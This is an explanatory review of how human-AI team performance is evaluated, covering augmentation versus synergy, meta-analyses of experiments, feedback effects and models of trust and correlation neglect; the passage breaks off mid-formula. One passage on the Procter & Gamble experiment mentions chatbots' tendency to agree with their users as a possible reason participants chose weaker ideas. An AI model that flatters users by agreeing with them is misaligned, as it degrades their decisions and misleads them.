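# Evaluating human-AI team performance

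## What is a human-AI team, and what does it have to beat?

Human-AI team evaluation measures how well people and AI systems perform a task together. A human-AI team, in the broad sense, is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task towards a shared result, such as a radiologist with an image classifier, a stock manager with a forecasting program, or a pilot and a photographer with an automated navigator. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a team needs to compare it both with the people before they had the AI and with the AI alone, because a team can outperform the people and still do worse than the AI. Running the AI alone is also often cheaper.

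An experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, shows how. They recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each person 30 items to label. Some participants sorted photographs of birds into ten species, and others judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people paid to invent them. A third of the participants on each task worked alone, and the rest saw an AI's answer beside each item before giving their own. The scores come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments). The last two columns are differences between scores, in percentage points.

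| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team | Team minus people alone | Team minus the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +14 | −4 |

The AI raised scores more on the reviews than on the birds. But on the reviews, the human-AI team still scored below the 73% that a participant would have gotten by copying the AI's answer all 30 times.

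The example works better as an illustration than as evidence. Cabrera and colleagues used mock AI answers instead of a real classifier. Every participant saw 22 right answers out of 30, and seven of the eight errors were in two small groups of hard items. Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate. Some also read a short warning on each hard item, giving the AI's accuracy on items of that sort. The team scores in the table appear to come from the participants who read these warnings, judging by the confidence intervals in the original paper. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not significantly outperform people alone on either task. On the bird task, with about 25 people per group, the team's lead over unaided people only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048, against a usual cut-off of 0.05). On a third task, with satellite photographs, unaided people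 scored about 90% and the AI made no significant difference.

### Augmentation and synergy

Write H for the score of the human alone, A for the AI alone and T for the team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of the same meta-analysis, give the definitions in this form:

- **Augmentation:** T > H. The team does better than the human alone.
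- **Synergy:** T > max(H, A). The team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

Synergy therefore implies augmentation, but augmentation doesn't imply synergy, as the hotel reviews show. Many theory papers call synergy "complementarity". In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) use the term "complementary team performance" for a level that neither member can reach alone. The hotel review result is also more typical than the bird result. Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation without synergy on average, and in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi and Wilson (2026) still call true synergy uncommon.

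The right standard depends on the alternatives. If an organisation can let the AI run unattended, a team that performs worse than the AI wastes people's time, at least on the measure in question, so the standard should be synergy. Where law, ethics or safety requires a human decision, the AI can't run unattended, so its score on its own is irrelevant. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as the standard in such cases. They also accept it for work like radiology or bail decisions, where a rare error can be so serious that a person who catches a few of them is worth including even if the AI is more accurate on average.

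*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) takes this view. People annotated videos with help from one of two AI systems, and the stakes were too high to leave either system unsupervised. The authors strictly needed only a comparison with unaided annotators, but they also compared the teams with each AI alone and found that annotators improved one system's result from 93.4% to 96.9% and the other's from 90.9% to 96.8%. They left time out of the synergy comparison because adding people to an AI is bound to make it slower, so a team can show synergy in quality but not in speed.

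Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, also criticize synergy as a universal standard, objecting that it is purely relative. If a person scores 52% on yes-or-no questions, an AI 54% and the two together 56%, the team has synergy but is barely better than tossing a coin. The usual definition also treats a gain of half a point like a gain of ten, and ignores the hours of checking or training needed to achieve it. An overall gain may hide a group of cases on which the team does worse. Nobody can measure synergy at the moment of decision, because that requires knowing the right answers. Ferrario and colleagues would keep synergy as one of several pieces of evidence about a team's reliability. That seems fair, because a buyer needs to know T itself as well as how T compares with H and A.

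### The main forms of team

Researchers disagree about what counts as a team. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) discuss definitions that require changing roles, two-way communication, shared awareness of the situation and trust. They complain that these definitions give researchers no practical way to tell an AI teammate from a tool. By this strict standard, the bird labellers probably had no teammate. The broad definition is enough for measuring performance, but the form of the team still matters because it determines which comparisons an experimenter can make.

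Most often **the AI advises and a human decides**. People had the last word in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers by how the team members depend on one another, who leads and how they communicate. They found this "AI assistant" arrangement in 18 studies (34%), the largest of their five groups. In a typical case, the AI suggests the breed of a dog in a photograph and the human makes the final choice. Their share is probably lower than 95% because they included only papers with some form of the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and a search for that phrase finds many studies of video games.

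Other teams have **divided subtasks**, fixed in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found this in only 3 of their 106 experiments. In one of these, an AI learned both to classify images and to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than the person and passed on the rest. The pair reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But a divided team can still do worse than people alone. When an AI drafted summaries and people edited them, the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people who wrote without it.

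**Joint action in real time** is common in the studies that Hughes and Habli collected. In *Rocket League*, a football game played with vehicles, a person and an AI each steer a car and pass the ball to each other. In a simulated reconnaissance flight, an AI navigates while one person flies and another takes photographs. Some of these tasks have no meaningful solo score. In one version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, each player can perform only certain steps, such as chopping or frying, so neither can deliver a dish alone, and any working team beats the solo baseline of zero. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave such tasks out of their analysis. The augmentation and synergy formulas are of little use here, and a comparison with an all-human crew would be more informative.

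People also do **open-ended work with a chatbot**, such as writing, planning or design. Hughes and Habli list groups of six to eight people who used an AI to generate ideas, summarise sources and draft reports for management coursework. Tasks with open-ended answers supplied only 34 of the 370 results in the meta-analysis. This is partly because researchers who test chatbots quantitatively tend to report results for people with and without the chatbot, but never for the chatbot alone, although it might do the job better and faster than the participants.

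### Three kinds of measure

Studies of human-AI teams report many quantities, which fall into three groups. Component measures describe one member alone. Examples are an AI's score on a benchmark (a standard test set), its consistency from one run to the next, and a person's unaided accuracy. Process measures describe how the team works, such as how much people trust the AI, how often they follow its advice, and how heavy they find the workload. The team result is how well the team did the task it was formed to do, which military and human-factors writers call mission performance.

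The bird experiment includes all three kinds of measure. The AI's 73% is a component measure and the team's 90% is a team result. For process measures, Cabrera and colleagues asked participants how far they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it and whether they would use it again. These ratings did not differ significantly between people who read the warnings and people who saw only the AI's answers. But the people with warnings were significantly more accurate on one group of hard items, two similar species of woodpecker on which the AI was right one time in five, and the questionnaire alone would have missed this difference.

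Component measures have a similar limit. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that testing the AI alone measures something different from testing the team, and that AI researchers often treat the AI's performance alone as the only thing worth measuring. The paper does not propose dropping such tests, which a self-driving system plainly needs. Its list of metrics separates team task performance from human-centred outcomes such as user experience and appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

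Evaluators who measure the team's result must still decide how far to follow its consequences. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on the task. Few studies measured effects on patients or the health system. A study can show that a radiologist and an AI label more scans correctly as a team without showing that patients live longer, which is the more important outcome for a hospital.

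### The three-arm experiment

A test for synergy needs three scores on comparable cases, under the same scoring rule: the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Each condition is an "arm" of the experiment. Without the AI-alone arm, an experimenter can establish only augmentation. Hemmer and colleagues note that studies showing that teams outperform people alone often don't test whether the teams also outperform the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported all three scores.

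For the human arm, the experimenter can assign different people to work with and without the AI, but luck may put the abler ones in one group. If the same people do both, they may learn from the first round. The experimenter also has to define "alone". *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a game of ordering stock. Its "human alone" players worked without the language model but still saw a recommendation from a conventional ordering algorithm, because many managers already work that way. The AI arm is usually the cheapest, since it needs no participants, but a language model can answer differently each time, so the experimenters ran theirs 100 times on each game and averaged the results.

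To compare results across experiments that score accuracy, time or quality, reviewers convert them to a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores within the groups), with a correction for small samples. In the usual approximation:

g = (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)) × (M_team − M_baseline) / S

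Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, the two Ms are the group means and S is the pooled standard deviation. The baseline is the human's mean for augmentation and the better member's mean for synergy. If two groups of 25 people have means 9 points apart and a pooled standard deviation of 15 points, the ratio is 0.60, the correction multiplies it by 0.984, and g is 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive g means the team did better than the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues reverse the sign for measures such as time, where lower is better.

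A large g may mean a large gain, or only that the participants had similar scores, so the raw scores are worth reading alongside it. If the standard deviation in this example had been half as large, at 7.5 points, the same 9-point gain would have given a g of 1.18.

### Why the better of the two is hard to estimate

To get the synergy baseline, max(H, A), experimenters estimate H and A from a limited sample and take the higher estimate. Because both estimates are noisy, the higher one is more likely than not to exceed the true value it estimates by chance.

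The size of the effect is easy to work out. (The figures here are illustrative arithmetic, not published results.) Suppose the human and the AI both truly score 70%, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, meaning that it typically misses the truth by about that much. A group of 25 people with a standard deviation of 15 points gives a standard error of exactly this size. If the errors are independent and follow the normal curve, the higher of the two estimates averages

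70 + 3/√π ≈ 71.7%.

A team that also truly scores 70%, the same as its members, will on average look 1.7 points worse than "the better of the two". With the same 15-point spread, that is a shortfall of about 0.11 in Hedges' g, caused entirely by the choice of baseline.

The bias shrinks as the gap between the members' true scores grows, because chance then seldom changes which one scores higher. With true scores of 75% and 70%, the bias falls to about a quarter of a point, and with a 10-point gap it is almost zero. Larger samples also reduce the bias, halving it if they bring the standard error down to 1.5 points. The bias is also smaller when the AI's score is known exactly. In the bird experiment, every participant saw exactly 22 correct AI answers, so only the human score was uncertain. In the 70% example, that alone would cut the bias from 1.7 points to 1.2. Vaccaro and colleagues use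 whichever member had the better average as their baseline, so the experiments in their collection with small samples and about equally good members probably make synergy look a little rarer than it is. An experimenter can avoid the bias by using one set of data to decide which member is better and a fresh set to estimate that member's score.

The baseline also errs in the team's favour, because the average human score hides differences between people. Suppose half of a workforce scores 60% alone, the other half scores 80%, and the AI scores 70%. The human average is 70%, the same as the AI's score, so the team has to beat 70%. If the weaker half copies the AI and the stronger half ignores it, the team average rises to 75%. That counts as 5 points of synergy, although no one has beaten both the AI and their own solo score. An employer may be quite content with this gain, but it comes from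 the right people relying on the AI and is no sign that any person and the AI thought better together than separately.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* applies this distinction to real players. Profit was scored on a scale where 1 is a very optimistic upper limit. Players with the language model averaged 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two baselines, and this gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. To test whether individuals gained, the analysis compares the team scores with a stricter baseline, the higher of each person's solo score and the AI's. Against that baseline, only one of the three games showed a clearly positive average effect.

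Nobody in the experiment played the same game both with and without the AI, so we can't tell how much any particular person gained. We can still use the data to work out a minimum for how many people gained. If 60% of the better-member scores are at or below some mark and only 35% of the team scores are, then at least 25% of people must have done better in the team than the better of themselves and the AI.

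## Do human-AI teams outperform the better of human and AI?

On average, human-AI teams don't outperform the better of the human and the AI, though they usually outperform people working alone. The best-known evidence is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions or performance measures, so the meta-analysis included 370 effect sizes, each expressing one comparison as Hedges' g.

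Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by g = 0.64, a medium to large effect (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Compared with the better of the two members, the effect was g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), a small but statistically significant shortfall. This estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out one paper, experiment or effect size at a time, so no single paper accounts for the shortfall.

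They conclude that, on the measures studied, either people alone or the AI alone would have been a better choice than the teams. But this holds only if someone knows in advance which to choose. In their supplement, they also compare the teams with the AI alone. The teams did slightly better, though not significantly (g = 0.30, −0.03 to 0.62). The teams did worse than the AI in the 249 results where the AI was the better member, but much better than it in the 121 where people were better. Replacing every team with its AI would therefore probably not have improved the average result.

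The results also varied widely, so the average effect of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular team will do. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7% for synergy, which means that almost all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a normal curve, about 42% of similar set-ups would show at least some synergy. Similarly, 140 of the 315 results (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy were above zero, though some of those will be due to chance.

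### Which teams gained and which lost

Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether features of the experiments could explain the variation. These are their estimates of synergy for some of the groups:

| Group of results | Number | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
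| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Simpler statistical models | 107 | −0.59 | −0.85 to −0.33 |
| Deep learning | 198 | −0.02 | −0.27 to 0.24 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The relative skill of people and AI made the largest difference. Teams outperformed their better member when people alone outscored the AI, and fell short of it when the AI outscored people. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was the better member in 67% of the results, and weighting the two group estimates by their number of results gives −0.21, close to the reported average. With an equal number of results in each group, the same calculation gives −0.04, or almost no difference between teams and their better members.

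Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit the bird and hotel review experiments, in which people who were better than the AI gained from using it, while people who were worse lowered its performance. They did not measure how well people judged when to trust the AI, so this remains a hypothesis. Other researchers point to correlation neglect, where people treat the AI's answer as new evidence even though it rests on information they already have.

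The difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on the few creation tasks, which had open-ended answers such as a text or a piece of code, was not. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people can supply the idea in these tasks while the AI fills in the routine parts. Results also varied considerably among decision tasks. Teams did badly when they chose between two options (−0.53) or estimated a number (−0.81), but the effect was slightly positive when they chose among several categories (0.11, not significant).

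Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or a figure for how confident the AI was, made no significant difference to synergy, though many researchers had tried to improve teams this way. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence figures and −0.29 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on who does which part of the task.

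The AI systems in this collection are now old. Over a quarter of the results came from simpler statistical models, and another 65 came from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which the researchers only pretended that an AI had produced the answers. With deep learning systems, the average synergy was close to zero. Average synergy also rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues call a potential sign of progress. Later results with generative AI don't support the expectation, reasonable in 2023, that synergy would become normal as the technology improved.

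Vaccaro and colleagues also list several limits. Their results apply only to the tasks and arrangements that researchers chose to study, which may differ from how people use AI at work. Some experiments scored participants on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500, but the analysis doesn't adjust for the difference. Most experiments used a single measure of accuracy, which leaves out time, money and the particular harm of rare errors. For augmentation, less precise experiments reported larger gains, a sign of publication bias, so the true figure may be below 0.64. They found no such pattern for synergy.

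### The role of feedback

Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to find out how good the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) recorded the design of every experimental condition in all 74 papers. In a typical experiment, the participant came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 papers had conditions with outcome feedback, which means showing participants the correct answer, usually after every case. These 10 papers supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

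Without feedback, participants can't compare the AI's record with their own, so they have to guess when to follow the AI. An explanation may even make their guesses worse, because it can make a wrong answer look convincing. A person who sees both the explanation and the correct answer can gradually learn which explanations to believe.

Berger and colleagues checked whether the data fit this idea by comparing synergy between results with and without feedback. They fitted many statistical models with different assumptions, including some that allow for publication bias, and averaged them, giving more weight to models that fitted the data better. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the models are right.

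| Results | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all results, the evidence that feedback goes with higher synergy was weak. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, was only 2.4. Among results where participants had explanations, it was 21, which is strong by the usual conventions, and synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The 2024 analysis may have found no effect of explanations because most of the experiments that used them gave no feedback, and explanations may have done harm in those experiments.

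The positive figure of 0.30 is much less secure than the negative one. Its interval includes zero, and it rests on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. According to the supplement, only four of the ten feedback papers used explanations, and one of them tested three different tasks. With so few papers, anything else they had in common could have produced the gain, such as an easier task or better-paid participants. Berger and colleagues added each of the features from the 2024 analysis to their model, one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. But none of the ten papers randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between studies and can't establish that feedback caused the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

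They also examined data from three studies that had published every participant's answers in order. Over time, participants moved towards the AI where it performed better, provided they had informative signals to learn from. This is somewhat better evidence of learning, because it follows the same people through the same task, but it is not evidence of synergy. Someone who learns to copy a better AI can match its score, but to exceed it they would also have to learn where the AI fails.

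Most of the ten papers report only an average over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with what people had learned by the end. Berger and colleagues therefore think their estimates may understate how much feedback can help. But nearly all the feedback in these experiments was correct and came immediately after each case. In many jobs, people learn the outcome late or never. A recruiter seldom finds out how a rejected candidate would have done, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning, so teams in such jobs may perform more like the teams in experiments without feedback than those with it.

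The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, makes stronger claims than these data support. Feedback is a promising explanation for part of the shortfall, but no one has yet shown reliable synergy across studies, even with feedback.

### Did participants have enough information?

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise the more basic objection that many experiments on AI advice gave participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. Researchers who conclude from such experiments that people are biased in how they use AI are blaming participants for a flaw in the design. According to Berger and colleagues, some of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis have this flaw.

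Suppose a participant has to decide whether to follow an AI's verdict that a hotel review is fake. A rational person would want to know how common fake reviews are, how often the AI is right about fake and genuine reviews, how good their own judgement is, and what they gain or lose by each kind of mistake. If the experimenter provides none of this information and gives no feedback, the participant may be unable to work out the best response. One participant may follow the AI and another ignore it without either reasoning badly.

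The hotel review experiment in the collection partly fits this description. Participants got no outcome feedback, so they couldn't discover that their own judgement was little better than guessing, which may explain why they trusted it too much. But Cabrera and colleagues had also overstated the AI's accuracy to them, which should have pushed them towards a better score. Anyone who believed the figure and had no strong opinion about a review had good reason to copy the AI, yet participants didn't fully act on it.

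Despite the objection, the average of −0.23 stands as a record of how the teams performed, because a team's score doesn't depend on what its members could have known. But it is weak evidence that people are irrational or inherently poor partners for AI. The objection is especially relevant where the AI outperformed the people, since participants who didn't know this could hardly be expected to defer to it.

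The objection also limits how far the average applies to workplaces. Some employers test an AI before introducing it and tell staff where it fails, so their teams could do better than the experimental ones. Many others provide a tool without this information, and experiments with poorly informed participants are fairly realistic for them. It is also unclear whether a little more information would be enough. Confidence figures, if accurate, supply some of what a rational decision maker needs, but they made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. Researchers could settle the question by giving the full set of facts to a random subset of participants and measuring how much of the shortfall disappears.

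### Experiments with generative AI

The 2024 collection contained few systems that generate text or images. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early chatbot trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trial therefore found neither augmentation nor synergy. The result is dated because the model is now several generations old, but the trial did compare doctors alone, GPT-4 alone and doctors using GPT-4.

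A much larger field experiment did not. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods maker, between May and July 2024. The employees spent a day developing new products, packaging or marketing for their own business units, and knew that managers would see the best proposals. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4 or, in July, its successor GPT-4o. Each pair had one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Everyone with the chatbot had an hour of training. Experts then rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

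| Condition | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 |

Individuals with the AI clearly outperformed individuals without it, by about 10% on the rating scale, and did about as well as pairs without it. This is good evidence of augmentation, from experienced staff working on real problems. The evidence is weaker for pairs, because those with the AI scored only about 0.15 standard deviations higher than those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Giving an individual with the AI a human partner made almost no difference to average quality.

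None of this can establish synergy, because no one measured what the AI would have produced by itself. This matters because a large share of participants took more than 75% of the sentences in their final proposals from the AI's output. They may have improved the result by asking good questions and rejecting bad answers, or GPT-4 may have been able to write equally good proposals without them. The researchers could easily have tested this by giving the chatbot the same problems and the prompts they had recommended to participants, then sending the results to the same experts.

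Other results from the experiment hint at what people contributed. Everyone first produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. The AI raised the average quality of the ideas, but pairs without it chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with the AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests several reasons, including chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. The chosen ideas were still better with the AI, because the gain in quality outweighed the poorer choices.

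Pairs with the AI were also the most likely to produce outstanding proposals. About 15% of theirs ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% for individuals without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this a "unique synergy" between human collaboration and AI, though not in the sense of a team outperforming the better of human and AI. The pairs' share was not significantly different from that of pairs without AI (p = 0.19) or individuals with AI (p = 0.06), and the share for the AI alone is again unknown.

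The largest collection of such experiments is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers peer-reviewed experiments in which people worked with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
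| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

Teams again showed a medium-sized gain over people alone and a shortfall against the better of the human and the AI. The shortfall looks larger than before, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. More capable technology has therefore not, on average, brought the teams in these experiments closer to synergy. The two figures for 2026 come from different sets of experiments. The augmentation figure uses 451 experiments, and the synergy figure uses only the 54 that also tested the AI alone. Those 54 may not be typical, because a researcher who expects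 the AI to do well by itself has more reason to test it that way.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues also found some differences from the earlier results. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002). Paid online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. Teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task had greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031). This last finding agrees with a suggestion from 2024, when only four effect sizes came from such teams. But these analyses, which the researchers describe as exploratory, tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so the synergy result could well be due to chance.

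The new analysis also calls for some caution because language models did nearly all the work. OpenAI's models screened 15,495 records, read the papers that passed, and extracted the numbers. A model from another company, Anthropic, then rechecked random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of those made after reading the full paper, and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. Two language models can make the same mistake, so an independent human audit would be more reassuring. Still, a gross error is less likely because the result closely matches the 2024 one, which people compiled by hand from different papers.

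The collection also lags behind the technology because it requires peer review. *The Cybernetic Teammate* appeared in 2026 with data from the summer of 2024, and other papers will have similar delays. Neither analysis can therefore show how teams perform with the strongest models of late 2026. Individual experiments can also contradict the average result, as the classroom inventory experiment did. Synergy with generative AI is possible, but most experiments that could have detected it have not found it.

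### What happens as AI overtakes people on more tasks

If the split by relative skill persists, better AI will make synergy rarer. In the 2024 collection, the AI was the better member in 67% of the results. If that share rose to 80% and the estimates for the two groups stayed the same, average synergy would fall from about −0.21 to −0.34. At 90%, it would fall to −0.44. These calculations rely on the older figures, and the estimates for each group may change as people and tools do. In *AutoAnalysis*, generative AI alone outperformed people by a wide margin on decision tasks, but the two performed about equally on creation tasks, so synergy should become rarer in decision-making first.

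There is also a simple reason to expect it when a person reviews an AI's answers. Let A be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is then

T = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c.

The team beats the AI only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, which requires

c / f > A / (1 − A).

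If an AI is right 73% of the time, the person reviewing its answers has to be at least 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for the team to do at least as well as the AI alone. The required ratio is 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time, and about 32 at 97%. A reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors can spoil up to 18% of its right answers before the team does worse than the AI at 73% accuracy, but only 1.5% at 97%. A team can therefore lose its synergy because the AI has improved, even if the reviewer is as good as before.

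People can still contribute to such teams. An AI can be better on average but bad at a recognisable group of cases, such as the two woodpeckers in the bird experiment. If the person takes over only those cases, f stays low and the team can still outperform the AI alone. The higher synergy of divided teams in *AutoAnalysis* is consistent with this, though it doesn't prove it. However, the person has to know which cases to take over, and these may change when a developer updates the model.

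A better AI can make a team look more successful against people alone even as the team falls further behind the AI alone. In the 2024 collection, augmentation (the team's gain over people alone) was 0.74 where the AI was the better member and 0.40 where people were. In *AutoAnalysis*, too, teams gained most over unaided people where the AI was stronger. An experiment that compares the team only with people alone cannot show whether the team did worse than the AI alone. Of the 451 experiments in the 2026 collection, 397 had no AI-alone measure.

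## Why can a team do worse than its better member?

A team can do worse than its better member because people seldom know which answer to follow in which case, and because they combine the AI's evidence with their own imperfectly. A perfectly rational person would do at least as well with the AI as either of them does alone, since someone who sees an AI's answer can always ignore it or always copy it. Researchers have built mathematical models of how real teams fall short of this, which help predict which teams will gain from an AI and measure how much the others lose.

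### What an AI adds to what a person already knows

An AI's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it can help a particular person. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value v of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that a decision-maker could achieve with it. The loss might be the number of wrong answers, or the harm they do. Let H stand for what the person knows about a case and A for what the AI reports. (Here the letters mean information, not scores.) The AI's marginal value to that person is

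v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H),

which is the value of both together minus the value of what the person already knew. It can't be negative, because a rational person would ignore useless information.

An AI's marginal value can be much smaller than v(A), its value to someone who knows nothing else. If an AI finds the same features in an X-ray as an expert radiologist, it may be very useful to a novice but add almost nothing to what the expert already sees.

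It can also be much larger. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI, using independent evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Either flag, considered alone, raises the probability of disease to just 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber those who are ill. If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to have the disease, neither flag alone would change a decision, so neither has any value by itself. But flags from both raise the probability to 83%. Among 100,000 people, doctors who treated everyone with both flags would treat 49 of the 100 who are ill and about 10 who are healthy.

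A developer can raise an AI's benchmark score without improving a team's result if the gain comes from evidence the people in the team already had.

People also don't always get the full marginal value. For squared error and some related measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

improvement over the person alone = v(A|H) − the cost of imperfect use.

A team does worse than the person alone when the person loses more by relying on the AI at the wrong times than they gain from its help. To avoid these losses entirely, people would have to know how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and how the AI's errors relate to their own. Hardly anyone knows all this, and participants were especially unlikely to know it in the experiments that Hullman and colleagues criticized for giving them too little information.

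### Overlap, awareness and trust

Correlation neglect is an easy mistake to make. A doctor who suspects pneumonia after looking at an X-ray may feel surer when an AI agrees, even though the AI looked at the same image. Economists have observed the same mistake in experiments on beliefs and investment. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out how much it harms a team's performance. The same six researchers wrote the earlier framework, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

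In their model, a worker answers a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The evidence consists of many separate cues, such as the physical principles that bear on a mechanics problem. The worker has some of the cues, the AI has some, and they may share some. Each adds up its own cues to get a single number, ℓ_H for the worker and ℓ_A for the AI. A positive number favours yes, a negative number favours no, and a larger number means stronger evidence. (Technically, it is the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes.)

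The capabilities τ_H and τ_A measure how much evidence each member has. A member with capability τ who answers alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for a capability of 0, 76.0% for 1 and 84.1% for 2.

The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the AI's evidence is new to her, to 1, when none of it is.

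The worker then combines the two numbers as w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A and answers yes if the total is positive. Her weights depend on two features of her behaviour. Awareness, α, runs from 0 if she treats the AI's evidence as wholly independent of her own to 1 if she judges the overlap correctly. Trust, β, multiplies the weight she gives to the AI, so that β = 1 is full trust and anything lower is undertrust. (Trust in this sense is a weight that researchers infer from decisions, and it may differ from the feeling that questionnaires measure.) The weights are

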